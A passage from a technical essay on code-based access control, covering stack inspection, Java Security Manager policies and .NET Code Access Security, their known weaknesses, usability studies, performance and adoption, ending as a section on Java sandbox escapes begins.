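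Most systems with stack inspection therefore banned or restricted tail calls. Fournet and Gordon show that the ban is broader than necessary. A tail call is safe if the called code has no permissions that the caller lacks and the caller has not asserted any privileges. This condition holds for most calls within one component.

Stack inspection can make a program's result depend on when it calls a function. In a simple functional language without side effects, a program can compute a value immediately or wait until it needs it, and the result is the same as long as the computation finishes. Under stack inspection, the later computation may have different callers on the stack, so a permission check inside it can have a different result. Stack inspection therefore affects programmers and compiler writers who never use permissions themselves, although vendors often promoted it as something they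 could safely ignore.

### What the check guarantees

Fournet and Gordon found it surprisingly hard to say in general terms what stack inspection protects. They studied it in a small model language, which Pottier, Skalka and Smith had introduced and which contains only functions and operations on permissions. In this model, the running program has a set D of permissions in force, which changes as follows:

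- When the program enters code with grant set R, D becomes D ∩ R.
- When code with grant set S vouches for the permissions in A, D becomes D ∪ (A ∩ S).
- A check for a permission succeeds if D contains it.
- When a call or a privilege assertion ends, D returns to its earlier value.

In the time-zone example, D starts with all permissions and shrinks to the dictionary permission when the editor calls the spelling checker. D stays the same when the spelling checker calls the date library, because the library's grant set contains everything. The library's privilege assertion then adds the permission to read the time-zone file, so the read succeeds. Fournet and Gordon prove that updating D in this way always gives the same results as searching the stack.

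The first guarantee concerns restricted code running on its own. If the code can claim only permissions in a set S, and every dangerous operation requires a permission outside S, then running the code with grant set S never leads to a dangerous operation. But this is a plain sandbox, which a fixed set of permissions would provide without searching the stack.

The second guarantee covers trusted code that calls untrusted code and discards the result. Fournet and Gordon show that if the whole program then carries out a dangerous operation, it would also have done so with the untrusted code removed, so the untrusted code is not responsible for the danger. The same restrictions on privilege assertions apply here, to both trusted and untrusted code.

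Real programs seldom discard the results. The editor calls the spelling checker to get a list of misspelled words. The guarantee also assumes that pieces of code affect each other only through calls and results, because the model has no shared mutable variables. In Java, a plug-in can also change objects it shares with other code.

### Code that has already returned

Abadi and Fournet describe the gap in stack inspection with three pieces of code, A, B and C. A calls B, B returns, and then A calls C. What C does may depend on what B returned, but B is no longer on the stack when C checks a permission.

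In their simplest example, a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file and then deletes the file with that name. The plug-in has no file permissions, but it can still return the name of the password file. When the program tries to delete the file, the stack contains only trusted code, so the check succeeds and the password file is deleted.

Instead of a file name, an untrusted plug-in can return an object of a trusted library class that deletes a particular file when started. The program then starts the object and deletes the file. The program's developer cannot easily prevent this, because the file name is hidden inside the object and the developer may not know that the class deletes anything. The library class could check permissions when the plug-in creates the object, but the library's developer would then need to know exactly what permissions the file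 code will later require.

Untrusted code can also use exceptions to evade stack inspection. Abadi and Fournet describe a trusted class that stores the name of its temporary file in a variable and deletes that file if an operation fails. A plug-in extends the class, overrides the operation, changes the variable to name the password file and throws an out-of-memory error. By the time the trusted code handles the error, the runtime has discarded the plug-in's frame. These programs are synthetic, but Abadi and Fournet say they resemble longer ones that occur in practice.

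A programmer can keep the plug-in on the stack by having it pass the file name to a trusted function that deletes the file, instead of returning the name. The plug-in's call is then still in progress when the function tries to delete the file, so the check blocks the deletion. Abadi and Fournet consider this practical for only a few sensitive interfaces, because every program that uses such an interface has to be restructured in this way.

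### Basing permissions on what has run

Abadi and Fournet proposed a different rule, under which a thread's current rights depend on all the code that has run so far. The runtime keeps these rights in a variable. Whenever code runs, the runtime removes any rights the code lacks, and it does not restore them when the code returns. In the password example, the runtime removes the file permissions when the program calls the plug-in. They are still missing when the program tries to delete the file, so the check fails.

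Trusted code can recover lost rights in two ways:

- **Grant** adds rights for the length of a block of code, much like `doPrivileged`. When the block ends, the extra rights disappear.
- **Accept** runs a block that may call untrusted code and restores the lost rights afterwards. The programmer should check the result inside the block, because using Accept means taking responsibility for what the untrusted code did.

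Suppose the editor gets a list of misspelled words from the spelling checker and then saves the document. Under the new rule, the save fails because the spelling checker has run and may not write files. To allow the save, the editor's programmer must put the call to the spelling checker inside Accept and decide which word lists count as harmless. If he forgets this check, the program breaks, whereas under stack inspection he might never notice the omission.

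The new rule never allows more than stack inspection does, provided that the grant sets are the same and no call leaves a thread with more rights than it had before the call. Switching to the new rule would therefore keep existing programs at least as safe, though some would stop working. Abadi and Fournet expected few problems, because few existing libraries relied on less trusted code. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann later raised the concern that the rule can prevent authorised code from running. Neither view is based on wide use, because Abadi and Fournet had not built their design into a complete runtime. They also gave no detailed performance measurements.

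Abadi and Fournet's design could also make the operating system a second barrier. The operating system cannot do this while .NET calls it with all the rights of the process, but they point out that each request could instead carry the thread's current rights. Windows already had a suitable mechanism, the restricted token, which removes rights from a process. But the process cannot regain those rights, so it would have to ask another process to carry out sensitive operations.

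The rule also doesn't track how data moves through a program, so it treats everything after the plug-in runs as suspect, even a save that doesn't depend on the plug-in's result. Fournet and Gordon had described stricter rules that attach the plug-in's restrictions to the values it returns. In the strictest version, a program carries out a dangerous operation exactly when it would do so with all the untrusted code replaced by code that does nothing. This guarantee is much stronger than stack inspection's, but the runtime would have to carry security information with every value. Abadi and Fournet considered full tracking of information too restrictive and impractical for general-purpose systems.

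### Checking permissions before the program runs

*A Systematic Approach to Static Access Control* (Pottier, Skalka and Smith, 2001) keeps Java's rule but applies it before the program runs. An ordinary type checker can establish in advance that a program never adds a number to a file. The paper extends types so that a checker can also establish that every permission check will succeed. A program that passes does not need to search the stack at run time.

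They started from security-passing style. Once the permissions in force are an ordinary argument of every function, a conventional type system can describe that argument along with the others. In a simplified notation, the label on an arrow lists the permissions that must be in force when someone calls the function:

```
readRules : String --{TZ}--> Rules

now       : ()     --{TZ}--> Time      (without doPrivileged)
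now       : ()     --{  }--> Time      (with doPrivileged)
```

The function `readRules` opens the time-zone file, so its label contains TZ. If `now` calls `readRules` without `doPrivileged`, the label of `now` also contains TZ. The spelling checker has only the dictionary permission, written DICT in the labels. Because {TZ} is not a subset of {DICT}, the type checker rejects the call to `now` before the program starts. When the library uses `doPrivileged`, the label of `now` is empty and the type checker accepts the call. The labels also make the spread of permissions visible, since TZ passes from each function to its callers until one of them uses `doPrivileged`.

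Types of this kind remove the overhead of the search, and a missing permission no longer stops a program halfway through its work. But the type checker needs the grant sets in advance, whereas a Java administrator could write the policy long after the developers finished the program. The model language also treats each permission as a fixed name. If a Java program builds a file name while it runs, a fixed name cannot specify exactly which file permission the program will need.

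The types also have the gap Abadi and Fournet described, because they predict the result of the same check. The untrusted plug-in that returns the name of the password file performs no protected operation, so its label is empty. The trusted program that deletes the file has permission to do so. The type checker accepts both, and the program deletes the password file.

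## .NET Code Access Security as released, 2002

CAS searched the call stack in much the same way as Java 1.2, but it covered every program written for the .NET Framework, including those already on the user's disk. The .NET runtime, called the common language runtime, loads code in units known as assemblies, each usually a single program or library file. The runtime worked out a grant set for each assembly from its origin and from rules stored on the machine.

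Box argues in *Security in .NET* that rights based only on the user suited the programs of the 1980s, but not newer programs that combined components from many organisations.

### Evidence about an assembly

When the runtime loads an assembly, it collects evidence, meaning facts about where the code came from and who wrote it. Suppose the document editor and its spelling checker are now .NET programs, and the editor loads the plug-in from `https://plugins.example.com/spell.dll`. The runtime has seven built-in kinds of evidence:

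| Evidence | Value for the spelling checker |
|---|---|
| URL | The full address of `spell.dll` |
| Site | `plugins.example.com` |
| Zone | Internet |
| Application directory | The editor's own directory, if the editor supplies it |
| Strong name | The assembly's name and version, and its author's public key |
| Publisher | The certificate of the company that signed the file |
| Hash | A short value computed from the file's contents, different for every build |

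The five zones were the user's own machine, the local intranet, trusted sites, untrusted sites and the rest of the internet. The runtime used Internet Explorer's settings to determine the zone of code from other machines.

The US National Security Agency's *Guide to Microsoft .NET Framework Security* (2004), written for administrators, calls the zone the weakest form of identification. Someone could change an assembly's zone without touching the CAS policy, so the NSA advised against using zones for access decisions, although Microsoft's default policy relied mainly on them. The NSA preferred strong names, which are hard to forge, but a strong name only helps if the administrator already knows whose key it contains. The key also never expires, and nobody can revoke it.

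### How code groups turn evidence into permissions

A policy consists of code groups arranged in a tree. Each group has a membership condition, such as "the zone is Internet", and usually a named set of permissions. The runtime starts at the top of the tree, with a group that accepts all code. If an assembly meets a group's condition, the runtime adds that group's permissions and examines the groups below it. If the assembly doesn't meet the condition, the runtime skips the whole branch. The main part of the default policy in version 1.1 looked like this:

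```
All code: nothing
    Zone is My Computer: full trust
    Signed with Microsoft's key: full trust
    Zone is Local Intranet: the LocalIntranet set
        All code: connect to the site it came from
        All code: read the directory it came from
    Zone is Internet: the Internet set
        All code: connect to the site it came from
```

Code with full trust has every permission. Under the Internet permission set, the spelling checker could read only files the user picked in a dialog box, and could store up to 10,240 bytes in a private area. Box says internet code received this set in version 1.0, but the NSA reports that it received no permissions in that version.

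Groups normally only add permissions, so an administrator can't take a permission away by leaving it out of one group. If the spelling checker is on the local disk, the My Computer group gives it full trust even if another group gives it almost nothing. To restrict it, the administrator has to mark the stricter group Exclusive, so that the runtime uses only that group's permissions. An assembly that matches two Exclusive groups doesn't run.

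### Three administrators and one small grant set

There were up to four such trees, one for each policy level. The enterprise level covered a whole organisation, the machine level one computer, and the user level one account. The fourth level covered an application domain, a subdivision of a process that keeps one .NET application's objects apart from another's. Within a level, the runtime took the union of the permissions from all matching groups. Across levels, it took the intersection, so an assembly received a permission only if every level granted it. By default, the machine level contained all the restrictions and the other levels granted everything.

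Suppose a company installs the spelling checker on Ann's laptop. The plug-in can save new words either in a local file or on a company server. The administrators of three levels each write an Exclusive group for its strong name:

| Level | What the administrator wants | Run | Read dictionaries | Save to a file | Save to the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Collect new words centrally | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
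| Machine | Keep new words on a laptop that is often offline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| User | Let the plug-in use either place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

Any one of these policies alone would let the spelling checker save words, but together they stop it from saving them anywhere, which no administrator wanted. Ann can't fix this at the user level because, as Microsoft's *Security Policy Administration Overview* explains, a lower level can only tighten a decision made above it. In *Exploring the .NET Framework 4 Security Model*, Dai (2009) later acknowledged on behalf of Microsoft's runtime security team that intersecting the levels could leave code with fewer permissions than intended.

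The enterprise administrator can mark his group as Level Final, which makes the runtime ignore the machine and user levels for this plug-in, so the plug-in can save to the server. The NSA warned that this attribute made the combined policy harder for administrators to understand and could lead to security lapses. In version 1.1, administrators also had to install a copy of the enterprise policy on every machine, because the runtime could not load it from a network server.

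Developers could narrow the result further by listing the permissions their assembly needed (M), those it could use but did not need (O), and those it refused (F). If A is the set that the policy levels allow, the grant set is

(A ∩ (M ∪ O)) \ F,

and the runtime refuses to load the assembly if A doesn't contain all of M. If the spelling checker's developer listed saving to a file under M, the plug-in would not start on Ann's laptop. If he listed it under O, the plug-in would start but would have to manage without saving.

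### Demand and Assert

Library code enforces the policy by calling Demand, which walks the stack much as Java's `checkPermission` does. Box illustrates this with the library method that looks up a machine's network address. The method has to call a Windows function written in native code, and calling native code requires a permission of its own. Microsoft's *Dangerous Permissions and Policy Administration* lists that permission among those that can let code get around the whole security system, so most callers should not have it. In simplified form, the method works like this:

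```
LookUpAddress(name):
    Demand(look up addresses)     // every caller needs this
    Assert(call native code)      // the callers don't need this
    call the Windows function
```

The spelling checker can therefore look up an address if the policy allows it, without being able to call native code itself.

Unlike `doPrivileged`, Assert enables only the permissions the programmer names. This limits the damage from a mistake, though not by much when the named permission is the one to call native code. As in Java, code can enable only permissions it already has, but .NET also requires a separate permission to use Assert. The NSA recommended giving that permission only to trusted developers with a record of secure coding, but the default policy gave it to all code from the local intranet. Intranet code had few other permissions to enable, which reduced the risk.

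Demand is the slowest of these operations because it may have to examine the entire stack. A programmer can write it as an ordinary call or as an attribute, a label that the compiler stores with the method. Anyone can read the attribute without running the program, but it can't include details known only at run time, such as the name of the file a user picks.

### A cheaper check on the immediate caller

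LinkDemand checks only the method that directly calls the protected one. The runtime makes this check once, when it translates the calling method into machine code.

Because a LinkDemand checks only the immediate caller, it allows the confused deputy problem to return. Suppose a library method that deletes dictionaries has a LinkDemand for file access. The spelling checker lacks that permission and can't call the method directly. But if the editor has a public function that calls the method, the spelling checker can call that function instead. The runtime checks the editor, which has the permission, and the library deletes the dictionary. A full Demand would have found the spelling checker on the stack and refused the call.

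A caller can also avoid a LinkDemand on a class by calling the method through an interface, which in .NET is a list of methods that a class must provide if it implements the interface. According to Microsoft's *Demand vs. LinkDemand*, the runtime then enforces a LinkDemand only if it is on the interface.

Companies also used LinkDemand to reserve a public method for assemblies signed with their own key, but this did not stop fully trusted code. Brown's *Beware of Fully Trusted Code* (2004) showed that such code could switch off CAS for its whole process with one line, after which every check succeeded.

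### Why Deny did not contain hostile code

Deny and PermitOnly restrict what code can do during a call without changing any assembly's grant set. When a method calls Deny, it marks its own stack frame with a set of permissions, and a stack walk checking for any of them fails at that frame. When a method calls PermitOnly, the walk fails at that frame for every permission except those in the set.

Deny looked like an easy way to contain a plug-in. The editor could deny file access, call the spelling checker and remove the restriction afterwards. Microsoft's *Deny and PermitOnly Are Not For Sandboxing* works through why this fails, and Brown had published the same attack in 2004. Suppose the spelling checker is on the local disk and therefore has full trust. When it tries to open the tax return, the stack looks like this:

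| Frame, newest first | Grant set | Mark on the frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Library opens the file and demands file access | Full trust | None |
| 2. Spelling checker runs | Full trust | None, or Assert for file access |
| 3. Editor calls its plug-ins | Full trust | Deny for file access |
| 4. Editor starts | Full trust | None |

If the spelling checker doesn't call Assert, the walk passes frames 1 and 2, reaches the Deny in frame 3 and raises an exception. So the plug-in's author adds a line that asserts file access. The walk now stops at frame 2, because the spelling checker has the permission and has asserted it on behalf of its callers. The walk never reaches the Deny, and the library opens the tax return.

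A LinkDemand doesn't walk the stack, so the Deny has no effect on it, even without an Assert. The .NET class for starting other programs has a LinkDemand for full trust. The spelling checker has full trust, so it can start any program the user can.

The attack works only if the plug-in has both file access and the right to assert it. If the plug-in lacks file access, the walk fails at frame 2 anyway and the Deny is unnecessary. Deny can therefore make a difference only for code that has a permission but can't assert it. Dai overlooks this narrow case in saying that using Deny is "always a security hole". But the editor's developer did not control the policy on a customer's machine, and the default policy gave full trust to every plug-in on the local disk.

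Microsoft deprecated Deny in .NET Framework 4, and its *Overriding Security Checks* states that the runtime stopped enforcing it. PermitOnly has the same weakness, but Microsoft kept it for a few unusual cases. To restrict the spelling checker reliably, the editor had to load it into an application domain that gave it a smaller grant set. The stack walk would then fail at the spelling checker's frame, and an Assert would not prevent this. Microsoft concedes that setting this up was complicated in the first versions of .NET.

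Deny was still useful to programmers who wanted to limit their own code or test which permissions a method needed, but it could slow a program down. According to Microsoft's *Special Permissions in the SSCLI*, the runtime tracks certain permissions that every assembly in an application domain has, and it can grant those without walking the stack. It can't use this shortcut when a Deny or PermitOnly is in force.

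### Opening a library to partially trusted code

Most library authors wrote for callers they trusted. A method that deletes temporary files might be safe when an editor calls it but dangerous when a hostile plug-in does. By default, the runtime therefore treated every public method of a library with a strong name as if it had a LinkDemand for full trust, which prevented partially trusted code from calling the library.

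An author could remove this protection by putting the `AllowPartiallyTrustedCallers` attribute on the library. Perficient (2006), a consultancy, reports that Microsoft added the attribute to version 1.0 at the last minute, while Microsoft's *Use of APTCA* (2006) dates it to version 1.1. The attribute exposed the entire library to partially trusted callers, including methods whose authors had never considered a hostile caller. Microsoft's *Deciding When To Enable Partially Trusted Callers* therefore told authors to review the code and test it with such callers before release.

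*Migrating an APTCA Assembly to the .NET Framework 4* (Rousos, 2010) gives a small logging library as an example. Its `DeleteLog` method asserts file access to the log's path and deletes the file there. Any caller can choose one of three fixed paths by number, but a LinkDemand requires callers to have unrestricted file access to set a different path. Without that LinkDemand, the spelling checker could set the path to the user's tax return and then call `DeleteLog`.

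The example is still vulnerable because other code can extend the logging class and override the method that returns the path, while the LinkDemand covers only the method that sets it. A hostile plug-in could override that method to return the path of the tax return, then call the inherited `DeleteLog`, which would assert access to that path and delete the tax return. Rousos offers the library as a simple, incomplete sample rather than as reviewed code. But a reviewer who checked only the calls to Assert and the LinkDemand could easily miss the problem, because each looks correct on its own.

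According to Microsoft's *Using Libraries from Partially Trusted Code*, an application without full trust could not call a library from its own code if the library lacked the attribute, and an administrator who wanted the application to work had to give it full trust. Some of the .NET Framework's own libraries lacked the attribute too, so an application that needed one harmless function from such a library could end up with every permission.

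### How CAS differed from Java's system

CAS shared the main elements of Java's design, including the rule that a new thread inherits the restrictions of the thread that created it. It also depended on type safety, but a permission could exempt an assembly from verification. Microsoft needed this exemption for languages such as C++, whose compiler produced code that the runtime could not verify. Fully trusted code had every permission, including this one, so it could bypass the type rules.

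The biggest difference from the Security Manager was that CAS by default applied a machine-wide policy to every .NET program, whether a browser had downloaded it or an employee had installed it. The Security Manager was off by default for programs started from the command line. The default CAS policy trusted programs on the local disk, so most programs were never restricted. Brown wrote in 2004 that the vast majority of .NET applications ran with full trust.

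When CAS did restrict a program, the restriction was often unexpected. If Ann's company moved the editor from her disk to a shared network drive, the editor's zone changed from My Computer to Local Intranet. It lost its full trust and might fail when it opened a document, although nobody had changed the program or the policy. Dai recalls that many people wondered why their applications stopped working after such a move. CAS did not apply to native programs, so an editor written in C could run from the same network drive with all of Ann's rights.

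## Writing Java policies, and how rarely it was done

A Java policy had to list every protected operation a program performed, including many that its developer had never thought of as security matters. Suppose the company that makes the spelling checker also runs a small Java server from which users download new dictionaries. The server's developer trusts his own code, but he worries that an attacker will find a bug in it and read other files on the machine. He therefore writes a rule that lets the server read one directory:

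```
grant codeBase "file:/opt/dictserver/server.jar" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/srv/dict/-", "read";
};
```

When he starts the server with the Security Manager turned on, it fails at once because it looks up a configuration setting and has no permission to do so. He adds that permission, and the server fails at the next operation. Eventually the rule looks like this:

```
grant codeBase "file:/opt/dictserver/server.jar" {
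    permission java.io.FilePermission "/srv/dict/-", "read";

    // find out where the dictionaries are
    permission java.util.PropertyPermission "dict.root", "read";
    // keep a log
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/var/log/dictserver.log", "write";
    // prepare for an orderly stop
    permission java.lang.RuntimePermission "shutdownHooks";
    // wait for users and accept their connections
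    permission java.net.SocketPermission "localhost:8080", "listen";
    permission java.net.SocketPermission "*:1024-", "accept";
    // list the dictionaries
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/srv/dict", "read";
    // let downloads finish before stopping
    permission java.lang.RuntimePermission "modifyThread";
};
```

Only one of the seven additions concerns what the server may read. The developer finds most of them quickly, because without them the server won't start or can't answer its first user. The last is needed only when someone stops the server during a download; without it, the server throws an exception while shutting down and cuts the user off. If the developer never tests that case, his customers will be the first to encounter the failure.

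This server uses no libraries, whose permissions would usually have to go into its rule as well.

*Access Rights Analysis for Java* (Koved, Pistoia and Kershenbaum, 2002) reports that documentation of the permissions a library needed was often missing, misleading or out of date. Developers therefore ran the code, noted what failed, granted another permission and tried again. Their tests rarely covered every path through the program, so some failures appeared only after release. Developers who wanted to avoid such failures granted more permissions than the program needed.

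### Why a policy could not protect just one thing

The developer would have preferred a rule such as "allow everything except reading files outside `/srv/dict`". A Java policy couldn't express this because its rules only added permissions. If he granted `AllPermission`, which covers every operation, the narrower rule about `/srv/dict` had no effect. OpenJDK describes a similar case, in which a developer wants to control only file reading, and concludes that the Security Manager offered no partial security.

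He could try to imitate the exception by granting every other kind of permission in full: all settings, all network connections and all runtime operations. But the runtime operations include `setSecurityManager`, which lets code replace or remove the Security Manager and so escape the limit on files. He would have to go through the runtime permissions one by one, which is the work he was trying to avoid. Even that might not be enough, because according to OpenJDK, some permissions let code combine several safe operations into an unsafe one that would otherwise require a stronger permission.

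A rule that subtracted permissions would have helped against honest mistakes, such as a server that doesn't check the file names its users send. It would have done little against hostile code, because a program that may do everything except read files can start another program to read them.

Developers could avoid the policy file by writing their own version of the SecurityManager class that examined one kind of request and allowed the rest. OpenJDK reports that NetBeans, a program for writing software, used a custom Security Manager to stop plug-ins from shutting down the whole application. This protected only against careless plug-ins. Mullan and Buckley warn that malicious code has countless ways around such interception unless a policy is also in force.

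### Ten programmers try to write a policy

Sun supplied a graphical program called policytool for editing policy files. In *A Usability Study of Security Policy Management*, Herzog and Shahmehri tested the Java 5.0 version with ten computer science students who knew Java, only one of whom had set up a policy before. The students received two downloaded components without source code and had to give each as few permissions as possible.

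The first component needed five permissions. The second needed only one, but its author had invented that permission and signed the code, so the students also had to register the signer's certificate. None finished without the evaluator's help. They found 23 problems with the program, which had no help feature and no examples. The most common difficulty was not knowing what to do next. The error message for a missing permission contained almost exactly the text that belonged in the policy file, but even fairly experienced programmers overlooked it at first.

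Four of the ten finished policies differed notably from what the task required. Two users pressed the button for a new policy entry when they meant to extend an existing one, and so granted a permission to all code. One user became impatient and selected every action for a file, including execution. Another left out a port number, which let the component connect to every port on a server instead of one.

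Ten students are too few to estimate how often administrators made such errors, and Herzog and Shahmehri attribute the worst error to policytool's layout. Someone typing the file by hand would not have made it. But each of these policies allowed too much, so the component ran normally and nothing alerted the user. One student realised only in the discussion afterwards that his policy was too generous, and asked for a check to catch this.

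Another student wanted a "-learn" option that would let the runtime collect the required permissions. Herzog and Shahmehri took up the idea and proposed a policy learner that would either consult the user's preferences or grant everything and keep a record for later analysis. It could also raise an alert when code read a file and then opened a network connection. An earlier research system, JSEF, asked the user about each missing permission while the program ran, but many servers have no screen for such prompts. If a learner grants everything instead, its record includes whatever the code did, without showing which actions the component needed and which it merely tried.

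### Deriving a policy from the code

Koved and colleagues, who worked at IBM, tried to replace trial and error with a tool that examines compiled code without running it. The tool first builds a graph of which methods can call which others. It then finds every call to `checkPermission` and works backwards, marking each method on the way with the permission being checked. If C(m) is the set of permissions that method m checks itself, and m calls the methods k₁ to kₙ, then the permissions that m requires are

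R(m) = C(m) ∪ R(k₁) ∪ … ∪ R(kₙ).

Methods can call each other in cycles, so the tool repeats the calculation until the sets stop growing. It handles `doPrivileged` and new threads the same way the stack search does. A class needs all the permissions that its methods need.

The main difficulty was keeping different callers apart. Suppose one method in the dictionary server opens whatever file its caller names. One caller always names the log, and another always names the list of dictionaries. If the graph contains the shared method only once, both callers appear to need both files. Almost all permission checks pass through the same few methods of the SecurityManager class, so this error affects the whole program. With the crudest way of building the graph, every class that needed any permission seemed to need every kind. Koved and colleagues avoided this by adding a method to the graph once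 for each combination of object and arguments it could be called with.

They ran the tool on a 933 MHz computer with 768 MB of memory:

| Program | Classes available to the analysis | Classes analysed | Time (seconds) | Memory for objects (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line test program | 5,446 | 378 | 38 | 65 |
| Three core packages of the Java library | 5,445 | 472 | 57 | 93 |
| javadoc, Java's documentation generator | 6,720 | 635 | 170 | 128 |
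| Part of ECPerf, a benchmark for business servers | 21,291 | 1,912 | 101 | 120 |

Static analysis this precise had a reputation for needing far more time and memory. Koved and colleagues did save some of both by skipping a few common classes that they knew never led to a permission check.

The two-line program installed a Security Manager and printed the location of the user's home directory. The tool correctly found that the program needed three permissions. Its result was also exact for a small program that read one file twice, once inside `doPrivileged` and once outside it. For the larger programs, Koved and colleagues published sizes and running times but not how many of the permissions were unnecessary, so their results are better evidence of the tool's speed than of its accuracy on large programs.

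The tool also had trouble with names that a program determines only while it runs. The dictionary server gets the location of its directory from the setting `dict.root`. The tool could detect that the server reads files, but not which directory it reads from. It could fill in routine lines such as `shutdownHooks`, but the developer would have to supply the directory name for the one line he had cared about from the start. If the server let its users name any file on the machine, the tool would report a need to read files and leave a person to decide which ones were proper. Koved and colleagues intended the output partly for such decisions, so that an administrator could approve or refuse the listed permissions before loading the code.

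IBM continued this work for more than a decade. *Access-rights Analysis in the Presence of Subjects* (Centonze, Pistoia and Tripp, 2015) describes a later tool, SARA, which produced policies for all the libraries studied in an average of 103 seconds each. About 5% of its findings were false alarms. Reflection and native code can hide a required permission from this kind of analysis, but SARA had ways to reduce that risk, and tests found no permission it had missed. IBM used SARA to get its WebSphere server through a security evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard.

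SARA's results show that a well-equipped vendor could produce usable policies for large Java libraries, but most developers still wrote policies by hand. Maass, who was developing sandboxing tools at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote on an OpenJDK mailing list (*Run-time configurable sandboxes*, 2015) that the Java sandbox was for most practical purposes impossible to use manually without causing problems, but "extremely handy" once tools automated most of the work. In *Proposal for a Java Policy Files Crafting Process* (2017), Fränkel worked out a manual procedure for Spring Pet Clinic, a small sample application, and called the task extremely time-consuming. Sun and Oracle had supplied only policytool, an editor that did not infer permissions, and OpenJDK removed it in JDK 10. In 2021 OpenJDK named the lack of tools for inferring and checking permissions as one reason developers had ignored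 the Security Manager.

IBM needed its certificate, so it had a reason to pay for the analysis and for specialists to interpret the results. Developers of ordinary servers had no such reason. They would have had to find a research tool, supply the missing names and rerun the analysis after every library update, all for a feature that was off by default. This probably explains the poor uptake better than any fault in the analysis.

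### How much the checks slowed programs down

Gong and Schemers had presented performance data in support of the Java 1.2 design, but users complained. One user tested a pre-release version of Java 1.4.1 on Windows 2000 and reported that installing a Security Manager "destroys performance". In his bug report, OpenJDK's *JDK 4748066*, he attributed the slowdown to the FilePermission class. The library created a new FilePermission object for each check, and creating it took longer than the check itself.

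In *Performance of the Java security manager*, Herzog and Shahmehri (2005) measured individual program statements that accessed a protected resource. These statements used between 5% and 100% more processor time with the Security Manager on. The range is wide because some operations take much longer than others. If opening a file takes 20 times as long as the permission check, the check adds 5%, but if reading an object in memory takes only as long as the check, the time doubles. Each check also created short-lived objects that the runtime later had to clear away, so Herzog and Shahmehri advised administrators to tune garbage collection. The order of permissions in the policy file could also affect performance.

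These figures apply to single statements. A whole program slows down less because much of its work needs no check. Safari Books Online's *Improving security application performance*, a chapter from a book on Java 9, estimates a slowdown of 10 to 15% for applications with a Security Manager. OpenJDK's developers tried to reduce this for Java 9, concentrating on how the runtime enforced the policy and evaluated permissions. *JEP 232* reports that only some of their changes helped.

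A loss of 10 to 15% would matter to a bank that runs thousands of servers, since it might have to buy more machines. It would hardly affect the dictionary server, whose protected operations are mostly slow ones on files and network connections. OpenJDK said in 2021 that the algorithm "often imposes an unacceptable performance penalty", but it gave no measurements, and whether the penalty is acceptable depends heavily on the program.

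OpenJDK also named speed as the reason the Security Manager was off by default. Three years later, Mullan and Buckley attributed the same default to the complexity of the permission scheme. Neither explanation can be complete, because Java 1.0 and 1.1 already trusted local programs fully, before Java 1.2 introduced the elaborate policies and the slower algorithm. Wette (2001), in *Java 2 Platform Security Exposed*, writes that the default let applets and applications run as they always had unless someone chose otherwise. Turning the checks on for every program would have broken most existing programs.

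### Who used the Security Manager

OpenJDK reported in 2021 that only a handful of applications, such as the search engine Elasticsearch, came with policy files restricting their own operations. A handful of frameworks also had them, including Tomcat, a widely used web server for Java applications. But Tomcat's file covered only Tomcat, so developers who built applications on it still had to work out the permissions for their own code and for every library they used.

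Many who did turn the Security Manager on took a shortcut:

```
grant codeBase "file:/opt/dictserver/server.jar" {
    permission java.security.AllPermission;
};
```

The server now works immediately and will continue to work after every update. The Security Manager still runs its checks, but the server's own code passes them all, so an attacker who exploits a bug in the server can read any file on the disk that the operating system lets the server read. OpenJDK calls this approach the path of least resistance.

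Mullan and Buckley's statement that most applications with a Security Manager did the same is based on experience, not a survey. Terse Systems' *Self-Protecting Sandbox using SecurityManager* (2015), written by a practitioner outside OpenJDK, similarly reports that server applications usually ran with the Security Manager disabled or with `AllPermission`. But its author also says that he had never worked on a project that used the Security Manager, so his account is better evidence that projects went without it than of what policies its users wrote.

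A policy that grants `AllPermission` can still be useful. The document editor could reasonably grant all permissions to its own code and only one to the spelling checker, because the stack search would still stop the plug-in from doing anything that required another permission. Someone counting applications that granted themselves all permissions would include useful policies like this one, unless they also examined what each application granted to other code.

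The most systematic evidence comes from *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox* (2015), a study by Coker and others at Carnegie Mellon of how benign Java programs dealt with the sandbox. In a passage that Terse Systems quotes, they conclude that developers regularly misunderstood or misused Java's security mechanisms, and that benign programs did not use all of the available flexibility. This supports the complaint that the system was too complicated, but it doesn't establish what share of all Java installations ran with a sandbox.

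From Java 17 on, the runtime printed a warning whenever someone enabled the Security Manager, and users could not suppress it. Companies adopted these versions widely, but Mullan and Buckley saw hardly any discussion of the warnings. This is better evidence of how rarely people used the Security Manager than a search of public source code, because the warning also reached private users. It did not reach companies that stayed on Java 8 or 11, and companies with an old application built around a Security Manager had more reason than others to stay on those versions. Some people who saw the warning may also have ignored it.

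### Whether low use meant low value

This evidence points to very low use by applications. It doesn't show that fine-grained permissions weren't worth having, because other explanations fit the same facts.

One reason few people wrote policies was that the Security Manager was off by default for local applications. Almost nobody turned it on, though the same class was available in the same runtime. Browsers installed it automatically for applets, so everyone who ran an applet used it. This difference in use is weak evidence of how useful the checks would have been to a server. The comparison is also imperfect, because a browser could apply one crude policy to every applet, while each server needed its own.

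The number of applications is also a poor measure of how much code the Security Manager restricted. In the mailing-list discussion, Maass named two common reasons to use the sandbox: libraries that a developer didn't fully trust, and frameworks that load other people's plug-ins. Eckenfels (2015), in *Run-time configurable sandboxes*, added a third, web servers that keep several customers' applications apart, but was sure that hardly anyone still used the sandbox for that. He guessed that the biggest user might be Google App Engine, a service on which customers run their own programs, but he was unsure how much of the platform Google had built itself. If he was right, a survey would have counted App Engine as one installation, although it ran code from many customers.

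Low use does count against the Security Manager in one respect. Developers had to write and maintain a policy to benefit from it, and in more than twenty years almost all of them chose not to, including many who ran servers on the internet and had good reason to fear attacks. Their choice shows that the protection they expected wasn't worth the effort with the tools they had. It leaves open whether they would have used the Security Manager if a tool had written most of the policy for them, because outside a few companies such as IBM nobody offered them that choice.

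## Escapes from the Java sandbox, 2003 to 2013

Browsers ran every applet under the Security Manager, so attackers had good reason to look for ways around it. An attacker who found one could put a hostile applet on a web page or add it to a popular site after breaking in. When a visitor opened the page, the applet escaped the sandbox and installed other software with the visitor's rights.

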